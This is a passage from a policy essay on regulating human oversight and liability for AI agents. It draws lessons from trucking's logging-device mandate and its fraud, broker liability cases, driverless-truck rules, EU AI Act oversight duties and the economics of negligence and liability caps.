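Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the one on crashes. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he reports a "very dramatic" fall in speeding violations across the industry from the eight months before April 2018 to the eight months after. He explains that carriers often bought speed-tracking software along with the logging devices, and that drivers slow down when the office can see their speed.

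That explanation fits large fleets better than drivers who own one truck and have no one in an office monitoring them. Bryan also compared August to March with April to November, so the seasons differed, and many trucks already had the devices in the first period. But fleet size can't explain the whole disagreement, since Supply Chain Dive reports that the 2019 paper found more speeding in fleets of all sizes once enforcement became strict.

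The Truckload Carriers Association had a different objection. Heller and Sanner, in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, argue that the mandate was meant only to make drivers comply with the limits on hours, which it did. They also argue that inflexible limits make drivers rush when traffic or a slow warehouse delays them. Their criticism of the limits has merit, but the government had forecast fewer crashes and deaths, so it is fair to judge the mandate on those too.

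The owner-operators' research foundation agreed that the devices had not improved safety and, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*, warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for speed limiters. Regulators who close one gap often do need another rule for the next one, and thin-margin firms then pay to comply with both.

Later crash totals are weak evidence of the mandate's effect. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found more crashes with injuries or deaths in the four years after the mandate than in the four years before. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks then fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024. These totals also reflect the pandemic, traffic volume and changes in cars, and they include no comparison group.

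### Evasion of the mandate

Some drivers kept breaking the hours limits even with a device in the cab. Among independent owner-operators, the share of inspections that found an intentional hours violation fell from 10.6% before the mandate to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, then leveled off. The researchers suggest that inspections are too rare to deter everyone.

Others bought devices that could falsify driving logs. On November 12, 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, removed 133 devices from its approved list, its largest removal ever. The agency says some suppliers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and create fake rest periods while the truck was moving, according to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026). It says some suppliers also uploaded false logs during roadside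 inspections, and that other logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 miles an hour because the shortened driving time no longer fit the distance.

Manufacturers certify their own devices, and a supplier that helps carriers cheat can win customers from honest ones. Suppliers therefore face the same kind of competitive pressure that makes carriers neglect safety. In FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*, inspectors say they find log fraud "every shift, at least once or twice". By then, FMCSA had revoked 308 devices and begun vetting new ones before listing them. The American Trucking Associations, whose members include many large carriers, now wants independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of suppliers, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*.

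Rules on AI oversight would probably have the same problem. If the law required logs of every human review, software companies could sell a product that falsely recorded two minutes of careful attention whenever a reviewer clicked "approve". An inspector would want the original records from the agent's builder as well as the deploying firm's copy.

Firms could also shift the harm to something the law doesn't measure, as truck drivers did when they sped up. If the law required a person to check every refused refund, a firm could have its agent keep asking for more receipts until the customer gave up. This would reduce the number of refusals while still letting the firm keep the money.

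### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed general duties of human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those of firms outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output. Article 14 requires builders to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

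Article 26 sets out the duties of the deploying firm. The firm must follow the builder's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

Dividing the work this way should help firms with thin margins. A builder can spread the cost of a readable display over all its customers, while a call center would struggle to pay for one alone. But the Act sets no limit on the number of cases per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An inspector could confirm that a reviewer had attended a course, but whether ten seconds per case was "effective" would be open to dispute.

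The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. The uses that count as stand-alone high-risk systems include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. In trucking, shipping and call centers, the Act reaches some unexpected places and misses some obvious ones:

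| Use of AI | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| Agent that decides refund requests | Normally no |
| Software that scores call-center workers | Yes, as employment |
| Software that assigns loads by drivers' past behavior | Yes, as employment |
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes, as an essential service |
| Safety software that manages road traffic | Yes, as critical infrastructure |
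| Driverless truck or ship's navigation equipment | Not directly; vehicle and marine equipment law applies |

A call center could therefore be legally required to have humans oversee the software that scores its workers' calls, but not the AI agent that refuses customers' refunds. This is partly reasonable, since a bad score can get a worker fired, while a bad refusal usually costs a customer $30. But a million bad refusals can do more total harm than a few unfair scores. The boundaries may become clearer when the European Commission finishes its guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes as still in draft.

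A firm that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. At the 3% rate, a firm with a 4% margin would lose three-quarters of a year's profit. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The firm with a million cases a year has $5 million of revenue, so it would risk a fine of at most $150,000. Under a rule with the same cap, inspectors would need at least a 12% chance of catching it each year for the expected fine to outweigh the $18,000 it gains by evading.

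### When required review becomes a formality

Laws that require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will notice errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found evidence that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Yet because a person is formally in charge, the public believes there is a safeguard, and both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can avoid responsibility for harm the algorithm causes.

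Competition makes this worse, because the cheapest way to comply is to review badly. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every case in the worked example. A careful review costs 60 cents, but a ten-second glance costs five. If glances catch 5% of errors, they prevent 7.5 cents of harm per case. Carefully reviewing only the riskiest tenth of cases costs an average of six cents per case and prevents 84 cents of harm. A firm that used to do this might switch to glancing at every case, which would leave customers worse off even though the firm reviewed ten times as many cases.

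Green made a similar point about people who review the decisions of Google's spam filter. Those reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

A ban on decisions made by software alone can have the same effect. EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious consequences for a person if they are based "solely" on automated processing. A firm can try to escape the restriction by having an employee approve each decision. European regulators say that a token gesture isn't enough, but they would have to look closely at the employee's working day to tell whether the review is real.

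Green's evidence concerns government, usually judges or caseworkers who receive risk scores. Reviewers of AI agents do catch some errors, and even the low detection rates in recent experiments made targeted review worthwhile in the worked example. His objection applies most strongly to laws that require a person to review everything, or that require human review without allowing enough time for it.

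Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The public would then have to review and approve those arguments before the agency could use the algorithm. Public approval has no obvious equivalent for a freight company, but a regulator could adapt the first step by refusing to count human review as a safeguard until the company had measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

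### A right to reach a person

Some laws require companies to let customers reach a person, but don't require a person to check the AI agent. Spain passed such a law for customer service in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. Large companies and suppliers of basic services must let customers speak to a person on request, and must answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

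These duties are easy to check, since any customer can test one by asking for a person, and the phone system records response times. Because the duty covers all large rivals, none of them can save money by making the human option hard to find. If one caller in ten asked for a person and each of those calls cost $2.00, the duty would cost 20 cents per case. That is the firm's whole margin in the worked example, so few firms could offer the option if their rivals did not.

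A legal right to speak to a person does little to help customers who believe a wrong refusal, because they have no reason to use it. The person who answers may also have only the AI agent's notes to work from, or may have no authority to reverse a refusal. A law could require that authority, and an inspector could check it by counting how often staff reverse the agent's decisions. A count of zero would mean either that the agent is excellent or that staff apologize to customers without correcting its mistakes.

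The US bill is also meant to keep jobs in the country. A call center in Manila can correct a wrong refusal just as well as one in Texas, so requiring the person to be in the United States adds cost without making mistakes less likely.

### A person in the truck

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the state has since begun to permit testing of such trucks, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies approved, and that the Teamsters union is suing over the new rules. The union also has jobs to protect, but that doesn't make its safety argument wrong.

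If the person cost $30 an hour and the truck averaged 60 miles an hour, such a law would add 50 cents a mile, compared with less than seven cents for one remote specialist per ten trucks in the earlier example. The person in the cab could deal with a blown tire or a fire, which a specialist in another city can't, but would probably be a poor monitor of a machine that drives correctly for weeks at a time. A legislature could improve monitoring more by limiting the number of trucks per specialist.

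Different state laws would also be a problem for freight that crosses state lines. The Department of Transportation published a strategy in September 2026 that includes federal safety standards and driverless freight corridors between states (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

Meanwhile, an old safety rule had come close to requiring a person on driverless trucks. A driver who stops on the side of a highway must set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the farthest goes 200 feet behind the truck. The regulators who wrote the rule assumed that every truck has a driver. A carrier running driverless trucks had to keep an observer on board or find another way to get a person to the truck in time.

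Aurora and Waymo asked for an exemption in 2023 so that driverless trucks could use flashing beacons on the cab instead of roadside warning devices. FMCSA (2024) refused in December 2024, and FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reports that the companies had not given the agency enough data. Aurora sued. In October 2025, FMCSA granted Aurora a three-month waiver, renewable unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem appeared (FMCSA, *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc*, 2025). Aurora then moved to drop its lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*.

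A year later the agency granted a five-year exemption to driverless trucks that qualify. The owner-operators' association questioned whether the beacons are as safe as warning triangles (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). Under US law, such an exemption must be likely to provide at least as much safety as the rule does, whether that safety comes from a person or a beacon. Aurora has suggested that FMCSA consider extending the exemption to trucks with human drivers (Overdrive, *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension*), who would no longer have to walk along a highway carrying triangles.

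Without an observer on board to set out warning triangles, carriers may still lose someone who could notice the smell of burning brakes. If lawmakers want a person there for that purpose, they should require it explicitly, because a requirement that exists by accident can disappear without anyone considering its other effects.

### Requiring a method or a result

The triangle rule and laws that require a human reviewer are duties of method, which prescribe what a firm must do. A duty of result sets an outcome, such as a wrong-refusal rate below 1%, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A call center could meet that limit with reviewers, a better model or a few cheap rule-based checks. This freedom is valuable in a thin-margin industry because the cheapest way to prevent harm keeps changing, and a law that specifies the method may keep every firm paying for an outdated one.

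A duty of result works when errors are frequent and the regulator can create its own test cases. Suppose a regulator sends 1,000 valid refund requests to each call center and fines any that wrongly refuses 15 or more. A center that wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests would pass about one time in ten, and one that wrongly refuses 1% would fail about one time in 12. Larger samples would make both mistakes less likely. The regulator doesn't rely on the firm's logs, so the firm can't pass by falsifying them, although it will try to recognize the test customers.

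The same approach fails for rare disasters. Regulators could not have used a limit on fatal crashes to judge the safety of Aurora's first 440,000 driverless miles, and a small carrier could exceed a crash limit through bad luck alone. People would have died before a regulator had enough crashes to be sure. The law therefore has to either require a method or set a standard for some outcome that occurs more often than the disaster.

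Since 2021, an order from US safety regulators has required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, whoever was at fault. The reports are a useful check on a company that counts only the collisions it attributes to its own software. But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

Reporting duties can also discourage firms from looking for errors. In the worked example, a firm with targeted review would find about three of the five errors in every 1,000 cases. A firm without reviewers might learn of about one, through a customer complaint. If a regulator published both figures, the firm with targeted review would appear to make three times as many errors, and its managers would have a reason to review less. To counter this, the regulator could treat errors that firms find and correct themselves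 leniently, and fine firms for failing to report errors that it discovers through complaints or its own tests.

A law could also require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that projects images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. A firm could mix 100 cases with known errors into its reviewers' work each month. At 60 cents a review, this would cost $60, plus the work of preparing the cases, and it would easily distinguish reviewers who catch 70% of errors from those who catch 14%. If the law required a detection rate of at least 50% on these cases, a ten-second glance would no longer comply. Someone other than the firm should choose the cases, because the firm could make them obvious.

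A response-time rule like the one in Spain's law could require remote specialists to answer 99% of driverless trucks' requests immediately, even during storms. In the earlier example, ten specialists sharing 500 trucks could barely meet this standard on an ordinary day, and a lone specialist with ten trucks could not. The rule would therefore favor large shared centers without setting the same number of trucks per specialist for everyone. Those centers would also need spare staff for storms. The companies keep the records that would prove compliance, so after the fraud with logging devices, a regulator would be wise to collect the requests directly from the trucks.

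## Liability for the harm agents do

If a firm expects to pay for the harm its agents do, it has a reason to check them even where no law requires checks. The firm decides how many reviewers to employ, and pays damages if it employs too few. This works only if someone notices the harm, brings a claim and wins it, and the firm has the money to pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays only if its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

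American courts often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank when the employee who looked after it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under his formula, a firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

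In the worked example, targeted review costs six cents per case and prevents 84 cents of harm, so a firm that skips it is careless. A firm is not careless for leaving the other cases unreviewed, because reviewing them all would cost another 54 cents and prevent only 21 cents of harm. The errors that remain after targeted review do 66 cents of harm per case, which customers bear under negligence and the firm bears under strict liability. If every victim sues and the firm can pay, targeted review is the firm's cheapest policy under either rule.

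Under a negligence rule, a judge or jury must decide how much review was enough, including whether a ten-second glance counted as review and whether the flagging software was good enough. Firms will therefore tend to buy precautions that look good in court, such as training certificates and approval screens. Strict liability removes the need for that decision and gives the firm a reason to make improvements that a court might never consider, such as switching to a better model or keeping agents away from the riskiest cases. But it would add 66 cents per case to the firm's costs, more than three times its margin, so the price would have to rise.

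A firm can be liable for skipping a precaution even if its competitors skip it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather reports because they had no working radio receivers. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise find a call center careless for not reviewing its AI agents' work, even if none of its competitors employed reviewers.

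Low detection rates give careless firms a better defense. A claimant usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Targeted review in the example stops 56% of errors, just enough to meet that standard. If reviewers caught only 39% of the errors they saw, targeted review would stop 31%, and a firm that skipped it could argue each time that a reviewer would probably have missed the error. The firm might win every case, even though skipping review had caused almost a third of the harm. An agent's logs could help a claimant by showing that a particular error was easy to spot.

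### Firms too poor to pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that liability is weaker when a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it might do. The firm can't lose more than it has, so it treats an accident as costing only those assets and takes too little care.

Suppose monitoring costs a trucking firm $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million crash from 1% to 0.4%. This lowers the expected harm by $30,000 a year, so the monitoring is worth its cost to society. But an uninsured firm that can lose at most $750,000 saves only $4,500 a year in expected damages, so it does not buy the monitoring. Under strict liability, a firm would need about $3.3 million at stake before buying it.

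Shavell found that a negligence rule can lead somewhat poorer firms to take care. A firm that buys the monitoring isn't careless, so it pays nothing even if its truck crashes. A firm that doesn't buy it has a 1% chance of having to pay each year. Buying the monitoring therefore saves 1% of what the firm could lose instead of 0.6%, and the break-even falls to $2 million.

| Most the firm can lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys monitoring for $20,000? |
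|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 | No |
| $2.5 million | $15,000 | $25,000 | Only under negligence |
| $5 million | $30,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

The lower break-even depends on courts making a careless firm pay for every crash. If courts excused the firm from paying for crashes that monitoring wouldn't have prevented, the break-even would return to $3.3 million.

Judgment-proof firms can also undercut careful ones. Under strict liability, a firm with plenty of assets spends $20,000 a year on monitoring and expects to pay $20,000 in damages. The firm with $750,000 in assets skips the monitoring and expects to pay $7,500. If each drives a million miles a year, the careful firm's costs are 3.25 cents a mile higher, more than three times what truckload carriers earned per mile in 2025. A shipper that always takes the lowest quote will tend to hire the carrier that can't pay for its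 crashes. Nearly 90% of carriers have five trucks or fewer, according to the freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026), so shippers have many small ones to choose from.

Evidence from factories supports Shavell's argument. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave American parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, mainly because they invested less in reducing pollution. Their parents had less to lose from pollution, but the factories were no poorer and no less able to control their emissions than before.

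### Carriers that reopen under a new name

An owner can deliberately make a carrier judgment-proof by putting the trucks in one company and the operating license in another. If the licensed company holds only $150,000, the monitoring in the example saves it $900 a year. After a bad crash or an order to shut down, the owner can register what the industry calls a chameleon carrier, a new company with the same trucks and drivers but without the old one's debts or safety record.

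In 2012 GAO looked for them by comparing new applicants' registration details with those of earlier carriers. It found 1,136 applicants with suspicious matches in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of the suspicious applicants from those years, 18% had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Some of the matches were probably innocent, for instance when a family business changed its legal form.

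Reopening under a new name also lets a company escape its reputation, because customers who would have avoided it don't recognize it. Courts can sometimes make the new company pay the old one's debts, but the injured person first has to discover the connection, and the new company may also have little money.

A small call-center outsourcer could do the same thing more easily. It rents its AI agents, so a creditor couldn't seize them as it could seize trucks, and the firm could run the same software for new clients under a new name within days.

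### Suing the broker who chose the carrier

If the careless firm can't pay, the law can let the victim sue a richer company that hired it. Freight brokers are an obvious target. A broker finds a carrier for a shipper's goods and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges, so it earns more by choosing a cheaper carrier.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* on May 14, 2026, that federal law does not block these lawsuits. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when another truck hit his, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the other truck's load. Montgomery said the broker should have known the carrier was dangerous, because regulators had given it only a "conditional" safety rating after allegedly finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours,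 its maintenance and its crash rate.

A 1994 law, later extended to brokers, bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking, but exempts their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Both sides accepted that state negligence law is part of that authority. Justice Barrett read "with respect to" as "concerning", and reasoned that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. C.H. Robinson, the broker, objected that this reading would let the exception nullify the rule, but states still can't regulate prices or routes for reasons unrelated to safety. C.H. Robinson also pointed to a neighboring provision that shields brokers from state regulation of trips within a state and has no safety exception. Barrett conceded that the difference was puzzling, but wrote that leaving it unexplained was better than rewriting the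 statute.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, thought the case was closer. Federal law requires carriers, but not brokers, to have liability insurance, which suggests that Congress didn't expect people to sue brokers over crashes. But federal regulators require brokers to do little more than choose a registered carrier, so without lawsuits almost nothing would make brokers consider safety. Kavanaugh accepted that carriers are best placed to monitor their own trucks and that brokers often can't compare carriers' safety well. Still, a broker sometimes knows that a carrier is unsafe, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the broker a reason to stop using it. He expected brokers who had acted reasonably to win in court, though at some expense, part of which consumers would pay.

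The ruling did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless.

### The $604 million verdict

Two months later, in a different case, a Dallas County jury awarded $604 million against C.H. Robinson, the carrier Lupus Superior and its driver. The driver had run into stopped traffic on a Mississippi highway in March 2021, and he and three other people died in the fire. According to FreightCaviar, the jury put 45% of the fault on the driver, 32% on the carrier and 23% on C.H. Robinson, the broker. It also found that the driver was working for C.H. Robinson's benefit and under its control. C.H. Robinson's share comes to about $139 million, but adding the driver's would bring it to about $411 million. MarketBeat (2026) reports that the company has $137 million of auto liability cover and $86 million for general liability.

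The judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. On October 16, C.H. Robinson said it was appealing and that the appeal would be lengthy. A higher court could still reduce or overturn the award.

The evidence of carelessness is disputed. Lupus Superior held the highest federal safety rating both before and after the crash, and had delivered nearly 270 loads for C.H. Robinson's customers. But the carrier was reportedly above the government's threshold for intervention in two safety categories, according to *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026). The brokers' trade association says the jury saw safety data that brokers cannot see. Lockridge also quotes a safety consultant who found warning signs in public records, including 28 changes to the carrier's operating authority in 13 years, mostly because its insurance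 lapsed and then resumed. Many of the driving violations the consultant cites happened after the crash, so no one could have known about them in 2021.

The two sides also disagree about what C.H. Robinson knew about the driver's health. The plaintiffs' lawyers say he told both companies that he was too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson says he never contacted it. It says that when the carrier reported he had stopped, it rescheduled the delivery for four days later and didn't know he had driven on.

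The finding about control could discourage oversight. In 2023 an Illinois appeals court freed another broker from an $18 million award because the broker had exercised little control over the carrier, according to Claims Journal (2023). A broker that tracks every truck and gives drivers instructions might prevent more crashes, but a jury could more easily treat it as the drivers' employer. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes how hard it is for brokers to oversee carriers properly without controlling them. Checking a carrier before hiring it seems legally safer. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), writing about shippers, expects documented, systematic vetting to help a company's defense more than it helps the case against the company.

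### Whether brokers now choose more carefully

Some brokers are already using fewer carriers. Daniel Ilg, who runs a brokerage in Illinois, used to choose among 15,000 to 18,000 carriers and now uses just over 8,000, according to Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026). His staff screen carriers only by government safety data and disregard what they know from experience, because the data is more likely to hold up in court. Other brokers are also dropping carriers and favoring larger ones. C.H. Robinson cites research suggesting that up to 20% of carriers may lose access to work, though the company is campaigning to change the law and so has reason to emphasize the disruption.

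These are signs of stricter vetting, but it is too early to tell whether crashes will fall. Large carriers have fewer crashes per truck on average, so moving freight to them may help. But a carrier with ten trucks can have a bad year by chance, and a broker who looks only at its official record may drop a careful firm.

Liability gives any one broker only a weak reason to pay for monitoring. In the example, a crash leaves $4.25 million that the carrier can't pay. If its brokers had to cover that amount, the monitoring would save them $25,500 a year, more than its $20,000 cost. But a broker that supplies a twentieth of the carrier's loads would save only $1,275. The monitoring would be worthwhile if the brokers acted together, for instance by all refusing carriers that didn't have it.

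Brokers want Congress to settle how much vetting is enough. C.H. Robinson's chief legal officer supports a bill to create a national standard for choosing carriers and denies that it is "a liability shield", according to FreightWaves' *Freight brokers pushing truck-fitness bill*. A clear standard would make vetting cheaper and lead brokers to demand the same things of carriers. It could also stop brokers from looking further, because if the top federal rating were enough, they would have no legal reason to ask why a carrier's insurance kept lapsing.

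Some brokers are judgment-proof too. Federal law requires them to have a $75,000 bond, but it covers unpaid freight bills, not crash injuries. C.H. Robinson's executives expect the ruling to put pressure on smaller brokers and lead to consolidation. That would leave victims with richer companies to sue, but small brokers with few assets to lose may keep winning business on price unless shippers start to care whether a broker could pay for a crash.

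### Clients of call centers

An online shop that hires a call center is in some ways like a shipper that hires a carrier. Texas courts have twice refused to hold shippers liable for drivers who worked for carriers the shippers had not hired directly, according to FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense*. DLA Piper warns that a shipper could still be liable if it took on a safety role and did it badly, or if it controlled the choice of carrier.

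The shop's position is simpler because it has a contract with its customer. If the customer is entitled to a refund, the shop owes it no matter who refused it. Existing law therefore already places liability on a party that is usually richer than the call center.

The best-known chatbot case did not involve an outsourcer, but it shows how a tribunal might reason. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that travelers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline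 to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It also found that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It did not say how much testing or review would have been enough, and other courts don't have to follow its decision. An airline that could show regular tests and a low error rate might have a stronger defense.

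### Sellers of agents

Two American cases suggest that people harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the company that supplies it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday directly, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her bring product liability claims. That case later settled. Both rulings only allowed the claims to proceed and did not decide whether the seller was at fault.

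An AI agent's builder may know more about how well a customer oversees the agent than a freight broker knows about a carrier's brakes. Anthropic, for example, can measure how often users approve its coding agent's requests. If a builder saw a call center's staff approving every refund decision within two seconds, it would have trouble claiming that it had relied on them to catch mistakes.

Europe is making it easier to sue builders. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A contract can't take these rights away.

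The claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, with some help from the court in technically complex cases. A rare mistake doesn't automatically make an agent defective, so judges will have to decide how reliable an agent should be. The directive also covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data suffered by individuals. It would cover a motorist hit by a driverless truck with defective software, but not a customer who lost a $30 refund, because that loss is purely financial.

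It also doesn't usually apply to the deploying firm. A call center that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, though a firm that substantially modifies an agent or sells it under its own name can be. Victims of careless review have to rely on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

### Contracts that move the loss

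Builders and deploying firms can divide losses by contract, ideally so that each bears the losses it can prevent more cheaply than the other. The builder can correct a fault in the agent for all its customers at once, while a call center that deploys the agent knows its client's refund policy and can review the risky cases.

Software sellers commonly cap their liability to each customer at the fees it paid over the previous year. Suppose the call center in the worked example pays the builder 25 cents per case and handles a million cases a year. The builder would then owe at most $250,000, although the agent's errors would do $1.5 million of harm a year without review. Even if the builder was entirely to blame, it would pay for only a sixth of that harm. If the call center has few assets and its client doesn't pay either, the client's customers bear the rest.

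A client can ask the outsourcer to promise to cover its losses, but the promise is worth little if the outsourcer lacks the money to pay. A retailer that relies on such a promise has the same problem as a broker that hires a carrier with $750,000 of insurance.

These contracts do not bind strangers, so a motorist injured by a driverless truck can sue both the carrier and the developer, however they agreed to share the damages. Once carriers own trucks that run Aurora's software, the developer may well be the richer defendant. American product liability is often called strict, but when a claim is about a product's design, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. They could then compare the cost of another sensor or more remote specialists with the harm these would have prevented, much as Hand did.

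### Caps on shipowners' liability

Shipping law limits liability even for owners who could pay. Most maritime countries set the limit by the ship's size. The United States still uses an 1851 law that lets an owner limit most claims to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the freight it was due to earn. The owner loses this protection if it knew, or should have known, about the negligence or defect that caused the accident.

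In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers. The ship's owner and manager asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They valued the ship at up to $90 million, subtracted repair and salvage costs, and added the freight. In late 2025 Maryland estimated that a new bridge would cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, so the cap would cover about 1% of the cost of the bridge alone.

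In October 2024 the two companies agreed to pay the federal government nearly $102 million for its response to the disaster, more than twice the liability limit they had asked for. At the end of 2025, Maryland and other claimants were still contesting that limit, with a trial due in June 2026.

The NTSB traced the first loss of power to a loose wire, which a label had kept from being fully inserted into its terminal. A closer inspection might have found it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that better inspections cost an owner $100,000 a year and prevent a $5 billion accident once in 10,000 years. They would reduce the expected harm by $500,000 a year. But an owner sure that its liability was capped at $43.7 million would save less than $4,400 a year in expected liability.

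The knowledge rule makes the incentive worse, because an owner that inspects its ships carefully may learn of a defect and lose the liability cap. Safety rules partly counter this by requiring a person on shore to monitor safety and have direct access to top management. If a law limited liability for AI agents in the same way, managers would have a reason to leave the agents' logs unread. The law could avoid this by removing the cap whenever the logs would have revealed the problem, even if nobody had read them.

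Liability caps make losses more predictable and may encourage investment in useful but risky businesses. They weaken oversight least when they are high enough that few accidents cause losses that reach them.

### Harms that never reach a court

A $30 refund is too small to sue over, as the US appeals judge Richard Posner pointed out in a 2004 case: "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." Moffatt claimed several hundred dollars in a tribunal designed for people without lawyers, and the decision still came 15 months after the chat. Most customers would have given up, and those who believed what the chatbot told them would never have filed a claim.

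In a class action, one lawsuit covers all the customers with the same complaint. AI agents should make it easier to assemble such a group. If a faulty agent misread the same policy 5,000 times, the affected customers all have the same complaint, and the logs may identify every one of them. But if each customer lost $30, their combined loss is only $150,000, which may not cover the cost of a complicated case.

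Companies can also block class actions through their terms of service. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that California could not stop AT&T from requiring each customer to arbitrate alone. European customers have better options because EU law lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people.

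Courts could instead raise the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that if a firm sometimes escapes liability, damages should equal the harm divided by the firm's chance of having to pay. If a shop pays for only one wrong refusal in 20, its harm share is 5%, too low to make targeted review worthwhile in the worked example. Awarding each successful customer $600 instead of $30 would restore the incentive. But if only one customer in 10,000 won a claim, the award would have to be $300,000, and a court is unlikely to order that much over a $30 refund.

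A firm that keeps good records of what its AI agents do makes itself easier to sue. A call center that records and checks its agent's reasons for refusing refunds can correct mistakes, but a customer's lawyer can ask for those records. A center that keeps none is safer from lawsuits unless judges hold the missing records against it.

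## Insurance as a check on careless firms

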